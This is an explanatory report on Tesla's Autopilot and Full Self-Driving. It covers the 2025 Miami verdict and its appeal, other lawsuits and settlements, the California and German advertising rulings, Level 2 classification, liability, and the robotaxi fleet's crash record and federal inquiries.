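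The plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore and Missy Cummings, named three features that the Model S should have had:

- **A restriction by location.** Autopilot would not have worked on Card Sound Road. McGee could still have dropped his phone while driving manually, but he would have had to steer, which makes it harder to search the floor. The NTSB had recommended such restrictions in 2017.
- **A camera watching the driver.** McGee had one hand on the wheel, so a check based on steering force was of little use. A camera could have registered that he was looking down.
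- **Automatic braking for objects outside the lane.** The Tahoe was off the road, and Tesla had designed the braking for objects in the car's path.

Tesla replied that the experts had found no comparable 2019 car with all three features, and that none of the most advanced cars of that year could, in tests, have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. This reply is strong on braking. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups in support of Tesla, adds that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more phantom braking. Tesla's reply is weaker on the other two features, because General Motors had been selling Super Cruise since 2017, with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped motorways.

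According to the legal study site Quimbee, Tesla answered the failure-to-warn claim by pointing to its owner's manual and the on-screen prompts that appear when a driver switches Autopilot on. Tesla also wrote that McGee had not read its warnings. This helps the company, since he would not have read a better manual either. But it also supports the plaintiffs' design argument, because a manufacturer that knows many owners don't read the manual has more reason to build the limits into the car.

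### The dispute over the crash data

Minutes after the impact, the Model S sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers and deleted the local copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have the data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker had helped the plaintiffs recover the data from the car's computer, and that Tesla had then found its own copy. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected the Tahoe and a person beside it but had not warned McGee.

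If they were right, the perception software worked and the fault lay in how the car responded to what it detected. Investigators of the crashes at Williston and Culver City never had camera data that would have let them distinguish a missed detection from a faulty response.

Tesla said it had made an honest mistake in handling the data. Judge Bloom had rejected the accusation that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, but she let the jury hear how it had handled the data. Tesla now argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers used that evidence to tell a false story of a cover-up. This argument has some merit, because nothing Tesla did with the data afterwards could have affected how the car behaved that night.

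### How the jury divided the blame

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility for an injury, so a manufacturer can be liable even when the driver is mainly to blame. In Florida each party generally pays only its own share, so Tesla does not have to cover McGee's.

The jury set Angulo's damages at $70 million, of which Tesla owes 33%, or $23.1 million. Tesla owes Benavides's estate $19.5 million, which is 33% of about $59 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's total is about $243 million. The $329 million in some headlines also includes McGee's share.

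If McGee had been hurt and had sued Tesla himself, his 67% share of the blame would have counted against him. In California he could still have recovered the other 33% of his damages. Florida would also have allowed this in 2019, but under a 2023 state law, a person more than half to blame for their own injuries generally recovers nothing. Benavides and Angulo bore none of the blame, and they had never agreed to supervise a Tesla.

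### The appeal

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August, with no known decision since.

The appeal contests both Tesla's liability and the amount of the award. Tesla argues that Florida law allows punitive damages only for conduct close to manslaughter, and cites a 2025 decision in its favour by a Florida appeals court in the Banner case, which arose from the Delray Beach crash. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. However, punitive damages depend on Tesla's own conduct, which could have been reckless even if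 the driver's was worse.

Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The possible outcomes are far apart:

| Outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
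| Verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $243 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's compensatory share | $42.6 million | $128 million | $170 million |
| Punitive damages limited to the same amount as that share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
| No punitive damages, and compensatory damages cut as Tesla asks | $23 million | None | $23 million |
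| Judgment for Tesla | None | None | Nothing |

The second row depends on which figure the court multiplies by three. If the court used the full $129 million in damages, the limit would be $387 million, and the jury's award would be within it.

### Why Tesla won in California in 2023

Two California juries decided for Tesla in 2023. In the first case, Justine Hsu's Model S swerved into a kerb on a Los Angeles street, and the airbag injured her face. In the second, Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at about 65 mph, hit a tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers were badly hurt.

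| | Hsu, April 2023 | Lee, October 2023 | Benavides, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sued | The driver | The driver's family and the passengers | A bystander and another bystander's family |
| Main argument | Autopilot and the airbag failed | A defect made the car steer off the road | The design let a driver stop paying attention |
| Tesla's main reply | She used Autopilot on a city street, against the manual | He had been drinking, and Autopilot may not have been on | He was looking for his phone and pressing the accelerator |
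| Tesla's liability | None | None | 33% |

The manual was most effective as a defence against claims by drivers. Jurors in Hsu's case told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself. In Lee's case, the jury voted nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect, and the plaintiffs also faced the difficulty of showing that Autopilot was engaged.

The plaintiffs in Miami did not need to prove a malfunction. They accepted that McGee had driven badly but argued that Tesla should have expected this from drivers, an argument similar to NHTSA's reasoning about foreseeable misuse. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* also points out that this was the first of these cases with a victim outside the car. Three cases, each before a different jury, are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

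### Settlements since the Miami verdict

Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot crash lawsuits between August 2025 and February 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. In June 2026 it settled a case over a pedestrian killed by a car using FSD. By early September it had also settled the Mendoza case, shortly before the jury trial was due to begin.

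The Mendoza crash resembles the one in Culver City but happened at more than twice the speed. At about 4 a.m. on 18 February 2023, a 2014 Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck at about 70 mph. The truck was parked across a lane of Interstate 680 in California to protect the scene of an earlier accident. The driver died and his brother was seriously injured, as 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reported.

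In May 2025 the judge in that case, Vince Chhabria, had called the name Autopilot misleading and let the plaintiffs pursue a fraud claim based partly on Musk's statements. Tesla settled about 16 months later, after the Miami verdict had shown how much a jury might award, though 凤凰网 attributes the settlement to Chhabria's ruling. The terms are confidential, and a settlement does not establish that Autopilot was defective.

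### California's advertising case

Consumer groups had complained about the name Autopilot for years before California acted. The Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2019) wrote to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that Tesla was leading buyers to think its cars drove themselves, and that regulators had ignored an earlier request. The DMV opened an investigation in 2021 and filed accusations against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in November 2023.

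Besides the two names, the DMV objected to a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla argued that this described a future product, but the administrative law judge who heard the case in July 2025 noted that Tesla had written it in the present tense.

The judge, as quoted in Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, found the name Autopilot ambiguous, since it can also mean an aircraft system that a pilot supervises, but ruled that Tesla had used the ambiguity to mislead. The judge called the name Full Self-Driving "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take that name literally.

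The judge proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence, so Tesla's Fremont factory could keep running. It said it would suspend the dealer licence if Tesla did not deal with the name Autopilot within 60 days (California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025)).

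Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. The ruling led Tesla to stop using the name Autopilot in its California marketing and, in January, to drop the Autopilot package from new cars in the United States and Canada, although the DMV had objected only to the marketing. On 17 February 2026 the DMV confirmed that it would not suspend either licence.

Four days before that confirmation, Tesla had sued the DMV to overturn the finding. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports Tesla's argument that the DMV had no evidence that California buyers were actually confused. No decision in that lawsuit is known.

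Owners who want their money back have had less success. On 16 October 2026, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a group. The court found no proof that all of them had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. It did not rule that the statement was true, but few people would pay for their own lawsuit to recover $8,000, FSD's last one-time price. The owners have asked the full court to rehear the case.

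### The German rulings

In July 2020 the Munich Regional Court in Germany ruled for the Wettbewerbszentrale, an industry body that polices unfair competition, and barred Tesla from using phrases such as "full potential for autonomous driving" in its advertising. It held that the name Autopilot and similar wording gave buyers the false impression that the car could drive without a person. An appeals court reportedly lifted the ban later, on condition that Tesla explain the system's abilities on its website.

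In another Munich case, which Der Spiegel reported in 2022, the court ordered Tesla to refund most of the €112,000 that a customer had paid for a Model X. An expert had found that the car did not reliably recognise obstacles such as narrowed lanes at roadworks and sometimes braked for no reason. Tesla argued that Autopilot was not meant for city traffic. The court replied that drivers could not reasonably be expected to keep switching it on and off, because doing so would distract them, so an instruction in the manual did not excuse the car's behaviour.

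### The 2016 demonstration video

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a Model X driving through California suburbs and parking itself. The video opened with text saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. Musk promoted the video as evidence of what Tesla's cars could do.

In 2022, lawyers for the family of the Mountain View driver questioned Elluswamy under oath about how Tesla's 2016 self-driving video was made. Reuters published his account in January 2023. He said the car had followed a route mapped in advance between a house in Menlo Park and Tesla's office in Palo Alto, using a type of detailed 3D map that customers' cars did not have. Drivers had taken over during practice runs, and one test car had hit a fence while trying to park.

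Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray what Tesla could build into the system, not to show accurately what customers could use in 2016. An engineering team may reasonably film a prototype on a prepared route, but the problem is that the opening text did not tell viewers about the mapping or the interventions. A buyer could easily have concluded that the law was the only reason to keep watching the road.

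### Explicit warnings and suggestive names

Tesla's best defence in all these cases is that it tells drivers plainly and repeatedly to pay attention. In its suit against the DMV, Tesla says nobody can buy or use the features without encountering such warnings. For an owner who reads it each time Autopilot comes on, "keep your hands on the wheel" is a more precise instruction than any product name.

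Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lawyer in Miami, argued that Tesla's choice of the word Autopilot showed it was willing to mislead people, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. There is good evidence that Tesla's names for its driver-assistance systems cause misunderstanding. Electrek reports that a poll presented by Tesla's own expert in the DMV case found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. IIHS had also found that the name Autopilot made more people think they could take their hands off the wheel.

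It is harder to show that a name caused a particular crash. The DMV needed to show only that the advertising was misleading, but Angulo and Benavides's family had to link their injuries to a defect or a missing warning. McGee's testimony that he trusted the car supports such a link, but that trust may have come as much from many uneventful drives as from the name or from Musk. Tesla objected at the trial to the use of Musk's predictions about future cars. Those predictions are weak evidence about McGee unless he had heard and believed them.

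### What comes out in court

Lawyers can obtain internal documents and question engineers under oath, which outside researchers cannot do. Without the Mountain View family's lawsuit, the public might still not know how Tesla made the 2016 video. In Lee's case the plaintiffs produced an internal Tesla analysis from 2017 that listed an incorrect steering command as a possible safety problem. Tesla said the analysis was a precaution against a theoretical fault, and the jury did not accept it as proof that Lee's car was defective.

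When Tesla settles a case, no jury evaluates the competing experts' accounts, and documents the lawyers have seen may stay confidential.

Even a full trial is a poor test of engineering. The Miami jurors did not have to say which of the three missing features persuaded them, so the 33% does not measure how much Autopilot's perception contributed to the crash. They also heard about Musk's promises, other accidents and the missing data. By the time they decided, the car's software was more than six years old and Tesla had replaced most of it.

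## Why Tesla keeps drivers responsible

Tesla's defence in court depends on the driver's duty to supervise, yet its taxis in Texas and Florida carry passengers without a supervising driver. Some of these taxis are Model Ys, which Tesla also sells to customers. In June 2025 a new Model Y running the taxi software drove about 15 miles from Tesla's Austin factory to its buyer's apartment building with nobody on board. Tesla then installed the supervised version, which required the buyer to supervise every later trip.

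Tesla publicly says it requires a driver because the software has to become more reliable and its older cars lack the computing power to drive without one. It also mentions regulatory approval. Its correspondence with California shows that classing FSD as Level 2 kept it outside the state's permit rules. Critics infer that Tesla also wants drivers to bear the cost of crashes, which is plausible, but no known document shows that this is a motive.

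### Reliability without a driver

Tesla has told customers that full autonomy depends on reliability "far in excess of human drivers as demonstrated by billions of miles of experience". But a good safety record with drivers supervising does not show that the software is safe without them. If the software made one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and drivers caught 99% of these errors, customers would have one crash every million miles. Without drivers, the same software would crash once every 10,000 miles, a hundred times as often.

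Two systems with the same supervised record can also differ greatly:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | One per 10,000 miles | One per 500,000 miles |
| Errors the driver catches | 99% | 50% |
| Crashes with a driver | One per million miles | One per million miles |
| Crashes without a driver | One per 10,000 miles | One per 500,000 miles |

Without driver supervision, System B is 50 times safer than System A, but its drivers have largely stopped watching. No one could tell A from B using Tesla's published crash rates, even if the company fixed every flaw in its comparisons.

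To judge readiness, Tesla needs to know how often drivers step in and what would have happened if they had not. On the April 2026 earnings call, Elluswamy said that Tesla has test drivers across the United States and that its engineers use simulators and practical tests to answer the second question (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). The method is sensible, but its results depend on guesses about what other people would have done. For example, if a test driver brakes for a cyclist, the simulator has to predict whether the cyclist would have swerved in time.

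Tesla has not published the results. Reuters reported that screens in Tesla's Utah office displayed the miles between interventions, and that a former employee saw the figure "go up and down like the stock market" without consistent improvement. This is one anonymous account, and the software has changed since. In a March 2021 call with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Tesla said driver interventions would have to fall to one every one or two million miles before FSD could move to a higher level of automation, according to the department's memo.

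Tesla's customers had driven close to 10 billion miles on FSD by April, but they were supervising it. Unsupervised driving is the direct test of whether FSD is safe without a driver, and there has been far less of it. Tesla's taxis had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by October, according to Lambert. A fleet would have to drive about 280 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than the national rate Tesla cited in 2016, one death per 94 million miles.

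Musk said on the April call that version 14 was already significantly safer than a human. He also said it would be wrong to deploy unsupervised driving on a very large scale while Tesla knew of software changes that would make it safer still. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if the software alone were much safer than a person, waiting would leave people with the more dangerous driver. Tesla may be less sure of the unsupervised crash rate than Musk suggested. It may also expect the public to forgive a machine less readily than a person, and Fortune (2026) mentions evidence that people hold self-driving vehicles to a higher standard.

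### Hardware 3

Tesla no longer claims that better software will be enough to let millions of its older cars drive unsupervised. Musk said in April that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised FSD. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that Tesla fitted this equipment from early 2019 to early 2023.

Tesla had sold FSD to these owners on the understanding that their hardware was sufficient, and some paid between $8,000 and $15,000, according to Teslarati's *Tesla confirmed HW3 can’t do Unsupervised FSD* (2026). In January 2025 Musk conceded that Tesla would have to replace the computers of owners who had bought the package. In April 2026 he offered them a discounted trade-in for a newer car instead. He also promised an upgrade that would have to include the cameras, but gave no price. He said Tesla would need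 to build small factories in major cities to do the upgrades because service centres would be too slow.

Musk said the main obstacle is memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. Hardware 3 has one eighth as much as Hardware 4. A driving network has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly. Suppose a Hardware 4 computer can read them just fast enough to process each of the 36 images a camera takes per second. With an eighth of the bandwidth, the same network would produce a result only every 0.22 seconds, and a car at 65 mph would travel more than six metres between results. Tesla can avoid the delay by using a smaller network. Elluswamy promised Hardware 3 owners a distilled version of FSD 14, a smaller network trained to imitate the larger one, but that version still needs a driver.

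Owners still don't know what they will get. Before the October earnings call, shareholders voted on which questions Tesla should answer and ranked one about free upgrades fifth. Tesla skipped it but answered lower-ranked questions, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

The hardware in a 2020 Model 3 is reason enough for the car to need a driver. Tesla says the Hardware 4 in a new Model Y is good enough for unsupervised driving, so that car must need a driver for some other reason.

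### California and the Level 2 label

California defines an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive without a person's constant control or active monitoring. A company that tests such cars on public roads needs a DMV permit and must report collisions and disengagements, which are occasions when the test driver took over or the system gave up control. These rules don't apply to Level 2 systems.

When Tesla released the FSD beta in late 2020, the DMV asked about its status. In letters that later became public, Tesla's lawyer Eric Williams replied that the city-street feature was Level 2 because there were things on the road it could not recognise or respond to, such as debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. He wrote that Tesla did not expect improvements that would shift responsibility to the system, so the final release would also be Level 2. He added that the company would obtain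 any necessary permits before offering the public a higher level.

Musk told investors something different. In January 2021, he said he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. According to the DMV's memo of the March call, Tesla's Autopilot software director, CJ Moore, told the department that Musk's public forecast did not match "engineering reality".

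The letters show that the Level 2 label spared Tesla from needing permits and filing disengagement reports, but not that Tesla kept drivers responsible for that reason. The system could not reliably handle debris or emergency vehicles, so it needed a driver regardless of the rules.

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Phil Koopman argued in 2022 that the Level 2 label was wrong. They pointed out that under SAE's standard, the level depends on what the manufacturer designs a feature to do, even if a prototype still has a safety driver. Tesla had sold FSD as a product that would eventually drive by itself, and Musk kept announcing when it would do so. On this view, the beta was a Level 4 system under test, and Tesla was using customers as untrained test drivers without the permits its competitors needed.

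Tesla said in its letters that the feature it was releasing would remain Level 2, and that anything more autonomous would come later as a separate step. This is a defensible reading of the standard, which assigns levels to features rather than to the neural networks behind them. The same network could support a supervised feature in one car and a driverless taxi service in another. But Tesla's position has become less convincing as the products have converged. By June 2026, FSD and the robotaxis used the same model, so pedestrians were exposed to the same software errors whichever label applied. Customers using supervised FSD have also helped develop that model by supplying driving data.

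In January 2022 the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering its earlier view, citing videos of dangerous use and NHTSA's investigations. The DMV is not known to have decided to reclassify FSD.

The dispute still affects Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area. Reuters reported that every car there has a human driver and that Tesla operates under the kind of state permit chauffeurs use. Lambert attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to give the DMV the data it requires for anything above Level 2. Tesla's requests for confidentiality in federal investigations fit that explanation but do not prove it. Tesla may also doubt that it would qualify for a driverless permit.

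Regulation is a weaker explanation in Texas. The state has allowed driverless cars since 2017, and Tesla runs them there, so state law does not explain why the owner of a similar Model Y in Dallas has to supervise it. Regulation is a real barrier in Europe. Musk said in April that he did not know when unsupervised driving might be possible there and that the timing was largely up to regulators.

### Who pays for a crash

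When a Level 2 car crashes, the injured person normally claims against the driver, whose insurer pays. To make the manufacturer pay as well, they have to show that the car was defective or the warnings inadequate. Proving this is expensive, although the Benavides verdict shows that it is possible. If Tesla declared that FSD needed no supervision, it would lose its main defense, which is that the driver should have intervened.

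Musk has taken different positions on who is responsible for crashes. In 2016 he compared a self-driving car to a lift, whose maker does not pay for every accident. He said that insurance would be up to the individual and that Tesla would accept responsibility only for a fault in its design. At a 2019 investor event, he said Tesla would probably be liable if a car in its planned robotaxi network crashed. Tesla has made no known promise to pay for crashes that happen while customers' cars are using FSD.

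The insurer Lemonade announced in January 2026 that it would charge Tesla owners about half as much per mile while supervised FSD was on. But the owner still buys the policy, and the price reflects the combined risk of the software and the driver supervising it.

A rough calculation suggests that whether Tesla could afford to accept liability depends largely on how reliable FSD is without drivers. Early in 2026, owners were driving more than 20 million miles a day on FSD, or about 7.3 billion a year. At Tesla's reported rate of one major collision per 5.5 million miles, they would have about 1,300 major collisions a year. If Tesla paid a hypothetical $200,000 for each, the annual bill would be about $265 million. Tesla could afford that, since monthly subscribers pay roughly $1 billion a year at the American price. But if removing the drivers made crashes 100 times as frequent, as in the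 earlier example, the bill would be more than $26 billion.

A manufacturer with a sufficiently reliable system could therefore accept liability and use that promise to sell cars. Some have made such promises for narrow tasks. Mercedes-Benz said in 2022 that it would take responsibility while Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system for slow motorway traffic, was driving. It left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class in early 2026, so the promise now has little practical effect. The Chinese manufacturer BYD promised in July 2025 to cover losses caused by its automated parking in China. Parking is slow, and most mistakes cost little. Tesla offers FSD on a far wider range of roads than either promise covers.

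### What replaces the driver in a taxi

Tesla's driverless taxis need substitutes for the person at the wheel, and most of these would be hard to provide for every customer.

The taxis work only in limited areas. In October the service covered six metropolitan areas, including the Bay Area, where humans drive the cars. Lambert describes most of the zones as small, with low-speed routes that largely avoid highways. When Reuters reporters tried the service in Dallas in the spring, all three rides left one of them about a 15-minute walk from his downtown destination, although it was inside the advertised area.

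Tesla also prepares these areas in advance, although Musk had described the software as a general solution that did not need high-precision local maps. Former staff told Reuters that for months before the Austin launch in June 2025, Tesla filmed the zone's traffic lights and signs, and employees labelled the video to train the software for those streets. One former employee said the car had been trained for a restricted zone: "You can't get creative outside of that." Tesla's labelling department in Utah doubled to about 300 people in the six months before the launch.

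This preparation gives Tesla a chance to find the places where the software fails, but the taxis do not follow a fixed track. Musk said in April that unsupervised driving would reach customers area by area because a city may have an especially complex junction, bad road markings or difficult weather. Such a check should find problems like the repeated red-light failures in Joppa, Maryland.

Remote staff are another substitute for a driver in the car. At the Austin launch, Tesla had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat and remote monitors who could take over the car. It began running some taxis without staff on board in January 2026. Remote help is useful even when the car is in no danger. Musk said taxis sometimes get "paranoid" and stop at railway crossings, or wait at a light that never changes. Several once got stuck in a left-turn lane in Austin after a Waymo had hit a bus. A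 customer driving their own Tesla can take the wheel in that situation and drive around.

Whether the taxis are Level 4 depends partly on how much the remote staff do. Motorhead counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports and questions Tesla's claim to that level. The claim holds if the operators were freeing cars that had already stopped safely, but not if they were watching continuously and taking over to prevent collisions, because they would then be supervising the cars as a driver does. Five cases without the full accounts aren't enough to show which they were doing. A remote driver also depends on a mobile connection, and at 30 mph a car travels almost seven metres during a half-second delay.

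Tesla chooses the roads its taxis use, keeps the cars clean and maintained, and can withdraw the whole fleet if it finds a problem. These have been larger advantages over customers' cars than newer software. The taxis were running variants of version 14.3 in April, and Elluswamy said in October that customers would get the taxis' software with version 15.

Responsibility for the driving also shifts to Tesla. The taxi passenger has not agreed to supervise anything and, unlike in Miami, there is no driver to share the blame. An injured person would still have to prove fault or a defect unless Tesla settled, but Tesla would be defending its taxi operation as well as its product.

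### Fleet size and crashes

As recently as May, Reuters put the Austin fleet at about 50 robotaxis, citing city officials. By 17 November, Tesla had registered 1,507 driverless vehicles in Texas, against Waymo's 1,321, according to 凤凰网's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Slightly more than half of Tesla's vehicles were Cybercabs, two-seat taxis with no steering wheel or pedals. Nine days later, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs. But a registered car is not necessarily in service, and *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that riders had logged only 518 of them.

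The mileage figures are also hard to compare. Compton (2026) gives Tesla's total for July in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, and Dow (2026) gives the total for early September in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. By late October the total was nearly two million. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether these included supervised driving.

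Tesla's taxi mileage probably included supervised miles. If all the miles were unsupervised, the fleet would have driven eight million of them in six weeks, or about 190,000 a day. The Tesla taxis registered in Texas by late November, including hundreds that had only just been registered, would have had to average more than 100 miles a day each. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles autonomously.

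Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin by February 2026, over an estimated 800,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) compares this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because robotaxi operators have to report even minor scrapes, which human drivers seldom report to the police. However, most of the robotaxis had a monitor on board who may have prevented other crashes.

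Elluswamy told investors in April that Tesla had "zero incidents" and that its NHTSA filings showed this. Given the 14 reports, he must have meant a narrower category, such as rides without a monitor or crashes above some level of severity. By July the company was saying "zero notable incidents".

The Cybercab was in eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Half happened during driverless taxi service, at no more than about 8 km/h (5 mph). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that the two crashes with reported injuries happened during faster tests with a driver. The total is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the taxi service is, though low-speed collisions can still reveal perception errors.

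In October Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report. According to a machine-written summary, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists hit in 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles). Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had about four crashes with airbag deployments over that distance. The total includes driving in California, where the cars have drivers, so the record is not purely driverless.

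Tesla's own data allows a stricter comparison. On busier local streets, manually driven Teslas with active safety features have 0.76 airbag crashes per million miles. Over two million unsupervised miles, that rate would produce about 1.5 crashes, with a one-in-five chance of none. The record is encouraging, but a fleet no safer than ordinary Tesla drivers could easily have achieved it. In February, the transport researcher David Zipper, quoted by Fortune, said nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than a comparable trip with a human driver. For Tesla, the answer was still unknown in December.

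### Certification and school zones

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the Cybercab on 3 September 2026, the day the car began carrying paying passengers in Austin. Tesla had certified that the Cybercab met all applicable federal safety standards, although the car has no permanently attached brake pedal, steering wheel or mirrors. Tesla may have concluded that a requirement for a pedal does not apply to a car without one.

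NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an inquiry, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, into the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on such conclusions. If the agency rejected Tesla's reasoning, the company might have to change the car or seek an exemption. The inquiry concerns the vehicle's legal compliance and will not show how well the software drives.

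NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Model Y and Cybercab taxis drive too fast when school-zone limits are in force. The agency opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. It had four reports, three from social media, and knew of no crashes. The evidence is thin, and NHTSA has made no finding.

The allegation still shows how responsibility for speed shifts to Tesla when there is no driver. School-zone limits often apply only at certain hours or while a light is flashing, so the software can misjudge whether one is active. Tesla makes the owner of a customer's car responsible for its speed, but a passenger in a driverless taxi has no accelerator or brake to correct a mistake, so Tesla has to get the speed right.

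### Whether customers' cars may drive alone

No customer's car may run unsupervised as of early December 2026. Musk has been forecasting the change for more than a decade:

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Full autonomy in about three years | Not achieved by 2018 |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla launched its first robotaxi service in 2025 |
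| July 2025 | Robotaxis for perhaps half the US population by the end of the year | Service in Austin and the Bay Area, with employees on board |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised customer cars, "probably in the fourth quarter" | In October, Elluswamy gave a target of the second quarter of 2027 |

These misses are a good reason to treat the 2027 target cautiously, though Tesla is closer than when it made the earlier forecasts because it now runs driverless taxis. The promise is also narrower, covering only cars that owners add to the taxi fleet, and only where that fleet operates. An owner in Chicago would gain nothing until Tesla opened a zone there, and an owner in Dallas would still have to supervise a trip that left the zone.

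Tesla may deliver some Cybercabs to private buyers before the end of 2026. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) argues that the buyers would not be able to use them, because the cars have no steering wheel and Tesla does not yet let privately owned cars drive without supervision.
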